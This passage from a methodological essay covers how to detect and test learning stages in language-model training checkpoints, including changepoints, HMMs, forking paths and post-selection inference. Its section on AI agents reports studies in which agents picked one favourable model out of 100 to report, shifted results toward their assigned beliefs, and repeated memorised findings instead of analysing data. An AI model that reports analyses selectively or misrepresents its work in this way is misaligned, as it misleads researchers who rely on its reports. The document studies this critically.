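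All 67 ruptures dates take one of five values: 3,450, 4,900, 6,850, 8,200 and 9,750. According to Centre Borelli's *binseg reference*, part of the library's documentation, its binary segmentation considers only every fifth position in the series unless the user changes a setting called jump. If Manna and colleagues kept that default, which they do not specify, only a few dates were possible. This would explain the repeated values, and it would mean that the three group averages agree closely partly because the options were so coarse. The two detectors' results also differ in meaning, because CUSUM gives the single largest difference, while the ruptures date is the first boundary detected, even if a later change was larger.

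### Hidden Markov models of training

An HMM can combine many measures and find states that several training runs share. In the model, the network is in one unobserved state at each checkpoint. Each state has typical values for the measures and a typical amount of variation around them, and there is a fixed probability of moving from any state to any other by the next checkpoint. Fitting adjusts these numbers to make the observed series as probable as possible, and the fitted model then labels each checkpoint with a state. Unlike a changepoint algorithm, an HMM can show that the network has returned to an earlier state.

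Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, first used HMMs to map training in this way. They described each checkpoint by 14 statistics of the network's weights, such as their mean, variance and overall size (the L2 norm), and how strongly the weight matrices can stretch an input. They rescaled each statistic to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over each run, and fitted one HMM to many runs with different seeds.

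To choose the number of states, they used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which is another name for Schwarz's:

BIC = (number of fitted parameters) × ln(number of observations) − 2 × ln(likelihood).

A lower BIC is better, so the first term acts as the penalty. With 14 statistics, each new state adds 14 means, plus 105 variances and covariances if the model also describes how the statistics vary together. Hu and colleagues calculated the BIC on runs not used for fitting, which guards against states that fit the quirks of particular runs.

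The number of states still depended heavily on the input. Across six training set-ups, the BIC selected three to six states with all 14 statistics and five to 15 with only the L2 norm. For a small transformer that learned modular addition (addition on a clock face), the number rose from six to 15, even though the runs were the same.

An HMM can divide training into states even when training is smooth. Hu and colleagues trained an image classifier from 40 seeds and found that it learned smoothly, with its weights growing steadily. The HMM still divided every run into the same five states. A changepoint algorithm similarly fits a staircase to a ramp. A sharp change can also occur within a single state. In modular addition, the network's training loss fell almost to zero as it memorised the examples, but the HMM assigned this whole period to its initial state.

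The states were more informative when runs took different paths. In modular addition, some runs passed through extra states on the way to the solution, and the share of checkpoints each run spent in each state explained 98% of the variation in how long it took to learn. This relationship is partly expected, because a run that learns late must spend longer in the states before learning. For the smooth image classifier, the states explained only 9%.

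### The PolyPythias transition dates

Van der Wal and colleagues applied this method to the ten runs at each of their five model sizes. They used five states for every size because five was close to the best number by the BIC in each case and using the same number made the sizes easier to compare. That choice fixes the number of transitions in an orderly run at four, so only their timing can differ between sizes. The table gives the average step of each transition and its spread across seeds, in thousands of steps, excluding the two outlier runs at the largest size. The last row shows where the boundaries would fall if each state contained a fifth of the checkpoints.

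| Model size (weights) | First transition | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5 ± 0.7 | 38 ± 3.5 | 72 ± 2.2 | 108 ± 2.7 |
| 31 million | 7 ± 0.7 | 42 ± 2.6 | 69 ± 2.1 | 104 ± 2.0 |
| 70 million | 6 ± 0.6 | 28 ± 3.1 | 58 ± 3.3 | 94 ± 2.5 |
| 160 million | 2 ± 0 | 18 ± 0.8 | 61 ± 1.5 | 100 ± 1.6 |
| 410 million | 18 ± 22.6 | 35 ± 24.1 | 73 ± 20.9 | 114 ± 4.9 |
| Equal numbers of checkpoints | 20 | 51 | 81 | 112 |

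For the four smaller sizes, the dates agree closely across seeds. Every run of the 160-million model changed state at the same checkpoint, giving a spread of zero, so on this grid the runs agree to within 1,000 steps. The first three dates for the 410-million model are much less certain. The spread of its first transition date is larger than the average date, even without the outliers.

One sentence in the paper does not match these dates. It places the first transition around step 1,000, the next two between steps 1,000 and 10,000, and the last around step 100,000. In the table, the first transition falls between steps 2,000 and 18,000, and every date for the second and third falls between steps 18,000 and 73,000. The paper's discussion places the second and third between steps 10,000 and 100,000, which fits the table, so the earlier sentence probably has the wrong powers of ten.

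The table shows no transition at step 1,000 for any model size. Only the 160-million-parameter model comes close, and three of the four boundaries always fall after most of the early abilities have appeared. The difference between the table and the text matters because the models' first abilities appear around step 1,000, so a reader who relied on the text would conclude that the HMM had found the same event in the weights.

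### How the grid affects both methods

Checkpoint spacing may be part of the reason. The HMM's log-likelihood is a sum with one term per checkpoint, so a better description of a period improves the fit in proportion to the number of checkpoints in it. On the Pythia grid, 143 of the 154 checkpoints are in the linear part, from step 1,000 on. If one of five states ended just before step 1,000, it would describe only 11 checkpoints per run and leave four states for the other 143.

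The same imbalance affects the squared error that changepoint algorithms minimize, because each checkpoint contributes one squared difference. Suppose a measure jumps from 0 to 1 just before step 1,000 and from 1 to 1.6 just after step 70,000, and the analyst allows one boundary. On the Pythia grid, a boundary at the early jump lowers the squared error by 17.4 and one at the late jump lowers it by 20.8, so the algorithm chooses the late jump even though it is smaller. For the same network on a doubling grid up to step 131,072, the reductions are 5.4 and 1.4, so the algorithm chooses the early jump.

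Saving checkpoints more often also tends to produce more boundaries. Doubling the number of checkpoints roughly doubles the reduction in error from a given boundary, but raises Schwarz's penalty by only 1.4 times the noise variance. This small increase would be correct if each checkpoint brought independent evidence, but neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights and often similar errors. Fearnhead and Grose note that positively correlated noise often requires a larger penalty than the usual formula gives.

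The grid may have pushed the PolyPythias transitions late, but this is an inference, not an established result. The later boundaries are roughly where they would be if the checkpoints were divided equally, which could happen if the HMM were cutting a gradual drift into pieces of similar size. Alternatively, the weight statistics may not change much when the first abilities appear, just as memorisation in modular addition left the state unchanged.

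A third possible explanation is the way the statistics were rescaled. Van der Wal and colleagues write that they standardised the statistics across seeds at each checkpoint, whereas Hu and colleagues standardised them over the course of each run. If this description is literally accurate, standardising across seeds removes any change in a statistic's average that all seeds share. The states would then reflect differences between seeds, and their boundaries may not match a development common to every run.

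### Weighting and resampling

An analyst can correct the imbalance by weighting each checkpoint by the amount of training it represents, but must choose whether to measure that amount in steps or in the logarithm of steps. Weighting by steps would give everything before step 1,000 less than 1% of the total weight in a Pythia run, making the early period even harder to see. Logarithmic weighting would give steps 1 to 512 more than half the total, although the models' answers are still random then. A heavy weight also makes one noisy measurement count as many, and the analyst has to adjust the penalty to the total weight.

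Another fix is to keep only a nearly log-spaced subset of the checkpoints. For Pythia, this could be every checkpoint up to step 512, plus steps 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and further doublings up to 128,000, for a total of 19. Ten seeds would then give 190 observations per model size. A five-state HMM with 14 statistics and full covariances has more than 600 parameters, so the analyst would need fewer statistics or a simpler model. Filling the gaps by interpolation would not help, because the algorithm would count the interpolated points as new evidence when they contain none.

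Fearnhead and Grose's software uses the position of each observation, so it can fit correct slopes to unevenly spaced data. They applied it to measurements from ocean models which, like Pythia's later checkpoints, are evenly spaced on the original scale but not on a logarithmic one. To stop the algorithm from placing several boundaries between two observations, they set a minimum segment length slightly above the largest gap. On the Pythia grid from step 1,000 on, the same rule would exclude any stage shorter than a doubling of the step number, even late in training, where the checkpoints are close enough together to detect much shorter stages. Each checkpoint also still adds one squared difference unless the analyst specifies otherwise, so using positions does not equalise the weights.

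For PolyPythias, researchers could test the grid's influence using only the public checkpoints. They could fit the same reduced HMM to the log-spaced subset and to a linearly spaced subset of equal size. If the first boundary moved towards step 1,000 only on the log-spaced subset, the grid would be the likely cause of the late dates. If the boundary did not move on either subset, the more likely cause would be the weight statistics or how the researchers rescaled them.

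## Choosing checkpoints and boundaries after seeing the results

Plateau detection, changepoint algorithms and hidden Markov models all have settings that analysts often choose after seeing the curves. Even an honest analyst who runs only one analysis can then report a boundary that chance produced. Gelman and Loken (2013) explain why in *The garden of forking paths*. A test's result depends on the data, y, and on the analyst's choices, φ, such as which observations to exclude and what to measure. The result is T(y; φ) if the analyst fixes those choices in advance, but T(y; φ(y)) if they depend on the data, in which case different data would have led to a different test. A 5% significance level keeps false positives to 5% only if the analyst would have run the same test whatever the data.

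The forking paths are the other analyses that the researcher might reasonably have run. They cause trouble even when the researcher does not intend to mislead and does not "fish" by running many tests and reporting the best. In one of Gelman and Loken's examples, a researcher expects Democrats to do better on a mathematics test about health care and Republicans to do better on one about the military. The researcher could explain a pattern found only among men by saying that men are more ideological, or one found only among women by saying that women are perhaps more sensitive to context. Both explanations are plausible, but the researcher would test only the one that the data suggested.

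The idea that a model learns grammar in stages can be made to fit several different results. A jump in accuracy would support it. If accuracy rose smoothly but some internal score jumped, the analyst could call that jump a hidden stage. The analyst could also interpret a plateau as a pause between stages.

### The choices in a checkpoint study

The table lists eight choices that an analyst might face when comparing the timing of two transitions, with a few reasonable options for each.

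| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | all public ones; every second one; a log-spaced subset | 3 |
| Measure | accuracy; loss; a score for an internal component | 3 |
| Threshold for calling an ability present | low; medium; high | 3 |
| Time axis | steps; logarithm of steps | 2 |
| Smoothing | none; light; heavy | 3 |
| Number of stages | three; four; five | 3 |
| Seeds | one run; the average of all runs; each run separately | 3 |
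| Dates that count as simultaneous | same interval; adjacent intervals; overlapping error ranges | 3 |

Together, the choices in the table allow 2 × 3⁷ = 4,374 analyses. Some combinations make no sense with some methods, and many would give the same answer. But even if only one in a hundred gave a distinct result, the analyst would have more than 40 results to choose from. The table also leaves out the choice of detector, which moved one boundary in Manna and colleagues' grammar study by more than 20,000 steps.

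Gelman and Loken add that these choices matter less when the real differences are large and the measurements precise. Pythia 1B's accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose from about 50% (chance) to more than 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens. No reasonable threshold or smoothing setting would make that rise disappear, but these settings could easily change when it appears to happen or whether it counts as one stage or two. Forking paths therefore threaten claims about exact timing and the number of stages more than the claim that the model learned something.

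### How often unrelated transitions coincide

Researchers use shared timing as evidence that a mechanism produces a behaviour, so they need to know how often unrelated transitions would coincide by chance. If two unrelated transitions are each equally likely to fall in any of the six doublings from step 1,000 to step 64,000, there are 36 equally likely combinations. In six of these, both transitions fall in the same doubling, so the chance of a match is 1/6, or 17%. In another ten they fall in adjacent doublings, so an analyst who also counts those as matches will find one with probability 16/36, or 44%.

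These figures assume that transitions spread evenly over logarithmic time. If every step were equally likely to contain a transition, just over half of all transitions would fall in the last doubling, and the chance that two share a doubling would be 34%. If half of all transitions clustered in one doubling and the rest spread evenly over the other five, the chance would be 30%.

How unlikely an accidental match looks depends on how the window in which induction heads form is measured. The window is a small enough share of a large model's training to make a match look very unlikely, but the amount of training also doubles over it. If the window were one of six equally likely doublings, a transition unrelated to induction heads would have a one in six chance of falling in it.

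An analyst who compares one mechanism with several behaviours has more chances to find a match. The table assumes that all the dates are independent and spread evenly over the six doublings.

| Behaviours compared | At least one in the same doubling | At least one in the same or an adjacent doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 44% |
| 2 | 31% | 69% |
| 3 | 42% | 82% |
| 5 | 60% | 94% |
| 10 | 84% | 99% |

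The chance rises even faster if a match between any two measures counts. Among four unrelated measures, at least two share a doubling 72% of the time. Among seven, at least two always do, because there are only six doublings.

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, measure the strength of evidence by dividing its probability if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a real link would always put both changes in the same doubling. A match with a single behaviour, chosen in advance, is then six times as likely with a link as without one. A match with at least one of five behaviours is only 1.7 times as likely. If adjacent doublings also count, the ratio falls to 1.07, and the match provides almost no evidence of a link.

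Leaving aside leaks of the right answer into the analysis, their formula for the chance that a search produces a false result is

1 − (1 − γ)ᵐ,

where γ is the chance for one analysis and m is the effective number of independent analyses. With γ = 1/6, this gives the middle column of the table. Measures of related abilities tend to change together, so ten of them might count as only three, which would lower the chance of a false match from 84% to 42%.

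Researchers can also estimate this chance directly. Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend running the whole analysis, including the rule for selecting results, on a case where the effect is known to be absent. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar test on a language model with untrained, random weights. The researchers gave the model 300 sentences from film reviews and tested whether activity along many internal directions, in every layer, correlated with the reviewer's opinion. Without a correction for the number of tests, some correlations were statistically significant, even though the model had learned nothing.

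Training more seeds may not reveal that two transitions coincide only by chance, because runs of the same design tend to reach a given transition at about the same step. Changing the design so that one transition moves, as Olsson and colleagues did with induction heads, is a better test of whether the other depends on it.

### Choosing checkpoints by their results

*Crosscoding Through Time* is a clear example of result-guided selection because the researchers openly describe how they did it. They wanted to know which internal features a language model uses for grammar at different points in training. They trained crosscoders, auxiliary networks that describe the activity of several checkpoints using a single list of features, and then estimated how much each feature contributed to subject–verb agreement at each checkpoint.

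In addition to the four Pythia checkpoints, they chose four each for OLMo 1B and BLOOM 1B using the accuracy and similarity curves. The OLMo checkpoints were at 2 billion, 4 billion, 33 billion and 3 trillion tokens, and the BLOOM checkpoints were at 550 million, 6 billion, 55 billion and 341 billion tokens.

Training a crosscoder on one GPU takes about six hours for two checkpoints and 12 hours for three. Training one for each of the 11,781 pairs of Pythia's 154 public checkpoints would take about eight years on one GPU. Covering every pair and triplet of four checkpoints would take 84 hours. The researchers acknowledge that their choice of checkpoints "can influence the takeaways" from their study.

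The descriptions of the chosen checkpoints do not depend on how the checkpoints were chosen. In Pythia, one feature responded to the letters "ans" in words such as "vans", and 53% of its total effect across three checkpoints came at the first, at 1 billion tokens. Another responded to nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions", and 82% of its effect came at the last, at 286 billion tokens. The plots of accuracy and similarity could not have shown what individual features respond to. The shift from fragments of words towards grammatical categories is therefore a new finding, although its timing might have looked different with other checkpoints.

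However, citing differences between the four checkpoints as evidence that transitions separate them would be circular. Crosscoders trained on other widely separated checkpoints might have found just as many features specific to each. The choice of checkpoints may also partly explain why the most important features were mostly common to the checkpoints at 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. The researchers had chosen 4 billion as the point after which performance was stable, so they could expect the model to work similarly at both.

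They repeated the analysis with pairs of checkpoints instead of triplets and saw the same trend. This is a useful check on the grouping, but the pairs came from the same selected checkpoints. To test the selection, they could have trained crosscoders on randomly chosen checkpoints with similar gaps between them.

A finding that is not circular can still depend on the choice of checkpoint. In BLOOM, the number of important features shared by English, French, Spanish and Portuguese fell slightly between 6 billion and 55 billion training tokens, then rose between 55 billion and 341 billion. The selection rule did not use this overlap, so it did not guarantee the dip. But the dip appears at only one checkpoint, and a neighbouring one might not show it.

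### Different checkpoints for different models

*Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* used a different list of checkpoints for each model family, partly because the early OLMo 3 checkpoints that the researchers needed are not public. The lists affected how many phases the researchers found, though there is no sign that they chose the lists to get a particular result.

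One study found three phases in how Pythia learned word forms such as "book" and "books": a flat start, a rapid rise and a plateau. The rise began before 100 million tokens. In OLMo 2, the study found only two phases, with the flat start and the rise combined. But the first OLMo 2 checkpoint it lists is at step 1,000, or roughly 4 billion tokens. A flat start as short as Pythia's would have ended long before then. The different number of phases is therefore no evidence that the two models develop differently.

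For OLMo 3, the first two checkpoints listed are step 0 and step 1,000, the latter again at about 4 billion tokens. In the main text, the researchers describe this model as having three phases, but in an appendix they describe it as having two, and the checkpoints are consistent with either description.

Their main conclusion is that models learn word forms before word meanings. The checkpoint lists cannot explain this order, because both curves for a given model use the same checkpoints, but the choice of measure might explain part of it. They measured the learning of meaning by how similar a word's internal representation was to its representation at the final checkpoint. That similarity must reach its maximum at the end of training, even if the model learned the meaning much earlier and later changes were unimportant. The curve levels off after 100 billion of Pythia's 300 billion tokens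 and at about 2 trillion of OLMo 3's 5.9 trillion, roughly a third of the way through each run. A measure tied to the end of training could produce this pattern, but there could also be a real delay in learning meanings.

### Rubin's objection

Exploratory researchers need the freedom to make choices after seeing the results, because they can't select a measure in advance for a transition that nobody has imagined. Gelman and Loken call it "completely reasonable" for scientists to refine their hypotheses in light of the data, and say they have often done so themselves.

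Rubin (2020), in *Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?*, argues that forking paths need not weaken the evidence. A p-value refers to imagined repetitions of a study. If each repetition follows the researcher's decision rule, different samples lead to different tests, and the researcher must correct for all of them. In conditional inference, the researcher instead imagines that every repetition uses the test that was actually run, so the other paths are not part of the calculation and require no correction.

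This argument fails for stage-boundary claims such as the following one. Suppose a training run has no transition, and an analyst could put a boundary in any of 20 places. The size of the jump at each place is scored, and the scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The analyst notices that the largest score is 2.0, at step 4,000, and tests for a boundary there.

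The analyst picked step 4,000 because its score of 2.0 was the largest of 20. In runs with no transition, the largest of 20 scores is at least 2.0 about 37% of the time, so the right p-value is about 37%. The chance of a score that high at step 4,000 alone is 2.3%, which would be the right p-value if the analyst would have tested that step whatever the scores were.

Bi, Markovic and colleagues (2017), in *Inferactive data analysis*, agree that inference should be conditional, but they also condition on what the analyst saw before choosing the test. They contrast this with an example from the statistician David Cox, in which a measurement comes from one of two populations, one more variable than the other, and someone tells the statistician which. The statistician should use that information, and it needs no correction because it did not come from looking at the result. An analyst who inspects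 the data to choose a test has already used some of the evidence, so the fair comparison is with other data that would have looked the same on that first inspection. Here, those data are runs without a transition whose largest score is also at step 4,000. The chance that their largest score is at least 2.0 is again 37%, because the 20 places are interchangeable.

Rubin's own treatment of multiple tests supports this. If researchers test 20 colours of jelly bean for a link with acne, he would not correct a claim about green ones alone, but he would correct a claim that jelly beans of any colour are linked to acne, lowering the threshold for each test from 5% to 0.25%. If the analyst had a separate reason to examine step 4,000, such as a change in the learning rate, a claim about that step would be like the one about green jelly beans. An analyst who would have accepted a boundary at any of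 the 20 places is making the broader kind of claim, so the 0.25% threshold applies, and 2.3% is well above it.

His argument works better for choices that do not depend on the result, such as leaving out a checkpoint because its file is damaged. It also works for predictions that follow from existing theory. For example, induction heads need previous-token heads, so the prediction that previous-token heads form first is equally sound whether an analyst recalls it before or after seeing the curves.

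Instead of preregistration, Rubin recommends that researchers publish their data and code, explain their choices, and show how the results change under reasonable alternatives. This suits checkpoint studies because anyone can download a public model and try a different threshold or set of checkpoints. Until recently, though, few readers had time to try thousands of combinations.

### When AI agents run the analyses

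AI agents can now write and run a complete analysis in minutes. In several 2026 experiments, researchers gave many agents the same data and question. The data came from fields such as finance, politics and health, not from network checkpoints, but the agents had to choose what to include and how to measure it, much like researchers who study checkpoints.

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had 150 agents test six hypotheses on one set of stock-market data. For the trend in trading volume, the choice between counting dollars and counting shares explained 95% of the variance in the agents' estimates. Written reviews by other agents hardly changed the spread. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports reduced it sharply, but mostly because the agents imitated those reports. Agreement on a stage boundary is therefore weak evidence for it if the agents have read one another's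 work. The experiment cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours, while the human study it was modelled on took about 27 person-years.

Prior beliefs can also influence the results. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave 160 agents opposing beliefs about four questions, such as whether immigration affects support for the welfare state, with twenty agents holding each belief. They told every agent to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds, could see the earlier results as it worked, and then chose one model to report.

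On the immigration question, the average estimates of agents with opposing beliefs differed by 0.020, which is 72% of the difference between human researchers with opposing views. The two groups of agents got nearly identical results in the first round, but the gap grew as they explored and again when they chose what to report. A gap of 0.008 remained after Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any real relationship, so the agents' choices alone could produce opposite findings.

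Reviewers read summaries of the final analyses and passed most of them. An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160, and a majority of human experts passed 31 of a sample of 40. Each analysis was defensible by itself, and the reviewers could not tell from its summary that the agent had picked it from 100 analyses.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, found that beliefs alone had a smaller effect. They ran 4,946 analyses using three datasets, four language models and five sets of instructions. Telling agents that a hypothesis was plausible or implausible changed the results only modestly. However, agents told to search hard for support supported the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often, depending on the dataset, than agents told it was implausible. An AI auditor rejected a third of all runs, which narrowed the differences but did not remove them. Belief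 alone may have affected the agents of Miao and colleagues more because those agents had to fit 100 models before choosing one.

Agents sometimes reach the same conclusion. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), reanalyses by language models supported the original conclusion in 95% of studies, compared with 83% for human reanalyses. Some of this agreement could come from memorized results. In pilot runs, Bertran and colleagues found agents repeating published findings from their training data instead of analysing the dataset.

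For checkpoint studies, the main change is the price of a search. Miao and colleagues paid about 1.6 cents per fitted model. At that rate, all 4,374 analyses in the table of choices would cost about $70, provided someone had already computed the measures at every checkpoint. A researcher who wanted a boundary near a particular event could have an agent search until it found one. This could also happen by accident, since a researcher who asks an agent to "find the transition" is already assuming that there is one.

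The written report may also leave out choices that affected the result. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) describes a tool that extracts the choices from agents' code and flags "silent decisions", which are in the code but not in the write-up. In a checkpoint study, a silent decision could be a line of code that drops every checkpoint before step 1,000.

Cheap analysis also makes it practical to run and report the alternatives. Gao and Xiao had one agent list the possible choices for a published paper, a second discard the invalid ones before anyone had seen an estimate, and a third run all the remaining combinations. They did this for ten management papers, at tens of dollars each. Five of the papers contained an explicit assurance of robustness that their own data did not support.

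Miao and colleagues propose reporting an m-value, the probability that an acceptable analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the published one. They estimate it from the agents' complete logs. When they applied it to the human immigration study, 13.5% of the reported analyses fell in the most extreme 5% of the range.

Researchers could adapt this idea to stage boundaries by having agents run several thousand analyses and counting how many find a boundary within, say, a factor of two of the published one. If only 5% do, the boundary probably depends on particular settings. Even if 95% do, the boundary could still be wrong if all the analyses share a flaw, such as too few early checkpoints.

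## Testing a boundary that was found by searching

After an algorithm places a boundary, a researcher may want to test whether the measure really differs on its two sides. An ordinary test compares the average before the boundary with the average after it and estimates how often noise alone would produce so large a difference. But the algorithm chose the boundary because the averages differ there, so the test is likely to give a significant result even if nothing changed.

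*Post-Selection Inference for Changepoint Detection Algorithms* (Hyun, Lin and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from genetics. An algorithm found two boundaries in measurements along a human chromosome. These measurements shift where the cell has gained or lost a stretch of DNA. Direct laboratory examination of the chromosomes had already confirmed only one of the two boundaries. The ordinary test gave a p-value below 0.00001 at the real boundary and 0.0005 at the false one, so a reader without the laboratory result would have accepted both.

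### The price of searching for the date

Economists often ask whether a relationship changed at some unknown date. The sup-F test computes a statistic at every candidate date and keeps the largest value. For a change in one average, the statistic is the squared difference between the averages before and after that date, divided by the squared standard error of the difference. The largest value has to exceed a critical value that it would exceed only 5% of the time if nothing had changed. The table shows critical values from Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*.

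| Quantities that may change | Date fixed in advance | Search over the middle 70% of the series | Search over the middle 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.79 | 8.68 | 9.71 |
| 2 | 5.97 | 11.72 | 12.80 |
| 5 | 11.07 | 18.32 | 19.57 |

These figures come from simulations and are slightly low. Anatolyev and Kosenok (2009), in *Another numerical method of finding critical values for the Andrews stability test*, calculated 8.86 and 9.90 for the two searches with one quantity. Searching therefore raises the difference required for significance from about two standard errors to about three. A statistic of 8.86 has a p-value of 0.3% at a date fixed in advance, but 5% after a search.

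The search leaves out both ends of the series because a date too close to an end has too few observations on one side. The Stata manual entry *estat sbsingle* cites Andrews's advice to leave out 15% at each end when there is no better information. On the Pythia grid, the first 15% of checkpoints run up to step 12,000, so the usual setting would rule out any boundary in the period when induction heads form. Leaving out 5% would exclude early checkpoints only up to about step 64, but would raise the critical value.

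The sup-F test asks whether the series contains any change. A significant result does not confirm every boundary in a five-stage division.

### A p-value that allows for the selection

Post-selection inference tests each boundary separately and takes account of how the algorithm chose it. The test statistic, D, is the average of the measure in the segment after the boundary minus the average in the segment before it. The selection event is the set of all possible data for which the algorithm would have chosen this boundary. If d is the observed value of D, the p-value is

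P(|D| ≥ |d|, given the selection event),

calculated on the assumption that the true averages are equal.

To calculate the post-selection p-value, a program varies the size of the difference D while leaving the rest of the pattern in the data unchanged. It finds which sizes would still lead the algorithm to choose this boundary, and compares the observed difference d only with those. Suppose D has a standard error of 1 and the algorithm would choose the boundary whenever D is above 2.2 or below −2.2. An observed difference of 2.5 has an ordinary p-value of 1.2%. Noise alone gives a difference beyond ±2.2 in 2.8% of cases, and 45% of those are also beyond ±2.5, so the post-selection p-value is 45%. An observed difference of 4 would still be convincing, with a post-selection p-value of 0.2%.

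For the false boundary in the genetic data, two versions of this test gave p-values of 0.050 and 0.027, neither of which is below 0.025, the threshold after correcting for two tests. Both versions gave a p-value below 0.00001 for the real boundary.

Hyun and colleagues also simulated series of 200 points with independent, normally distributed noise. When the series contained no change, the p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a 5% threshold gives 5% false positives. When the noise had more extreme values than a normal distribution produces, the p-values were too small. A correction based on resampling the noise fixed this in their example, but they warn that it is not valid in general.

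Valid tests of this kind can miss real boundaries, especially if they condition on more than necessary. In *Improving Power by Conditioning on Less in Post-selection Inference for Changepoints*, Carrington and Fearnhead (2024) reduced this problem by simulating new versions of the data around each boundary and taking a weighted average of the resulting p-values. They tested the approach on series of 1,000 points whose mean switched between 1 and −1, with a noise standard deviation of 1. The table shows the average number of real boundaries that each method detected and found significant after a correction for multiple tests.

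| Real boundaries | Found by the earlier method | Found with ten versions of the data | Series with a false positive (ten versions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.5% |
| 4 | 2.78 | 3.42 | 1.5% |
| 9 | 5.56 | 7.23 | 2.1% |

Both methods gave at least one false positive in 3% of series with no change, so the gain in power did not come from a looser standard. On real genetic data, 15 of 38 detected boundaries were significant under the earlier method and 27 under the newer one.

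*Exact Post-Selection Inference for Changepoint Detection and Other Generalized Lasso Problems* (Hyun, G'Sell and Tibshirani, 2016) shows how to turn a post-selection test into a confidence interval for the size of the difference at the chosen boundary. The method does not give a range for when the boundary occurs.

### Why one training run is a poor fit

The standard versions of these tests assume that the measure stays at one level between boundaries and that the noise at each checkpoint is independent. Neither assumption is likely to hold within a training run, where neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights and often similar errors.

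Suppose the noise at neighbouring checkpoints has a correlation of 0.8, and the correlation falls by the same factor with each further checkpoint. The variance of an average over many checkpoints is then (1 + 0.8)/(1 − 0.8) = 9 times what it would be with independent noise, so its standard error is three times as large. A difference of three standard errors, calculated as if the noise were independent, is therefore only one standard error when the correlation is included. Even at a boundary fixed in advance, noise would produce a difference at least that large 32% of the time instead of 0.3%.

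Duy, Toda and colleagues (2020), in *Computing Valid p-value for Optimal Changepoint by Selective Inference using Dynamic Programming*, allow for correlated noise if the analyst knows the correlations or can estimate them from series with no changepoint. However, researchers rarely have a training run that they know contains no transition. According to Perron and Yamamoto, economists have extended tests of the sup-F type to errors that depend on one another over time. But Duy and colleagues warn that tests relying on long series often give too many false positives when the series is short or strongly correlated. A series of measurements from 20 or even 154 checkpoints may be both short and strongly correlated.

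Smooth drift is a harder problem because it makes the hypothesis of equal averages false. If a measure rises in a straight line from 0 to 10, its average is 2.5 in the first half and 7.5 in the second. With enough data, a post-selection test will correctly reject that hypothesis, even though the line has no boundary. Measuring each checkpoint more precisely only makes the result more significant.

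Testing a narrow window around the boundary reduces the effect of drift, but the window may cover a lot of training. Carrington and Fearnhead used ten observations on each side. The same window around a boundary between steps 512 and 1,000 on the Pythia grid runs from step 1 to step 10,000. A significant result would show only that the measure changed at some point in that period.

### Finding a boundary on some seeds and testing it on others

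Researchers usually want to know whether networks of a given design go through a transition, not just whether one network did. For that question, each run counts as one observation, however many checkpoints it has. Extra checkpoints only add detail about the same run, so checking whether the result recurs requires training with new seeds.

An analyst can also search for a boundary on some seeds and test it on others. With the ten PolyPythias runs of one size, the analyst could use five to choose the measure, settings and boundary, then test that boundary on the other five. The search cannot have fitted the noise in runs it never used, so an ordinary test is valid.

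Hyun and colleagues tried a similar split within a single series, finding boundaries in the odd-numbered observations and testing them on the even-numbered ones. This is valid when the noise is independent, so it would not work for checkpoints whose neighbours share the same fluctuations. The search also located boundaries less well because it had only half the data. Splitting by seed avoids the problem of shared fluctuations, but it also leaves less data for the search and is impossible for a large model trained only once.

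The test on the held-out seeds should measure abruptness, because a steady slope also gives a higher score after the boundary than before it. One option is to take the rise during the proposed transition and subtract the average rise in the equally long periods just before and after it. This is zero for a straight line or a quadratic curve, and positive for a short burst of improvement. The analyst has to choose whether to measure the periods in steps or in the logarithm of steps, because a curve that is quadratic in steps is not quadratic in their logarithm.

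Each held-out seed then gives one number. If there is no burst, and positive and negative values are equally likely, all five will be positive with probability 1/32, or 3.1%. Four seeds could not reach the 5% level with this test, because their smallest possible p-value is 6.25%.

The analyst should calculate the number for each seed before averaging, because the average of abrupt curves can look gradual if their transitions come at different steps. The LLC stages that recurred in further seeds of Hoogland and colleagues' models passed a similar test, if the researchers kept the settings they had chosen on the first seed. But replication across seeds does not identify the cause. For example, all runs of one design share a learning-rate schedule, and a change in it could bend every curve at the same step.

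### The vocabulary spurt

Developmental psychologists faced the same question about how children learn words. Many believed that children learn slowly until they know about 50 words and then switch to a faster stage. Several theories attributed this "vocabulary spurt" to a mental change, such as realising that everything has a name.

Researchers often identified the vocabulary spurt by a threshold, such as ten new words in two and a half weeks. Using that threshold, one study found a spurt in 13 of 18 children. But a child whose learning speeds up steadily will eventually cross any such threshold.

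Ganger and Brent (2004), in *Reexamining the Vocabulary Spurt*, compared two curves for each child's rate of learning, y, in new words per day, at a vocabulary of x words. A logistic curve represents a slow stage, a transition and a fast stage:

y = a / (1 + e^(−b(x − c))),

where a is the final rate, b sets how sharp the transition is, and c is the vocabulary size at its midpoint. The alternative was a quadratic curve, which also has three adjustable numbers but no transition. They counted a spurt only if the midpoint fell within a plausible range, 20 to 90 words in the main analysis, and the data were at least 100 times as probable under the logistic curve as under the quadratic.

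Only 5 of 38 children met this standard. In the main group of 20, whose parents had kept daily word lists, nine children had a midpoint in the right range but only four passed the full test. One of the others had a midpoint at 31 words, but the logistic curve explained 61.2% of the variation in that child's learning rate and the quadratic explained 62.0%. An analyst who fitted only the logistic curve would have reported a transition at 31 words.

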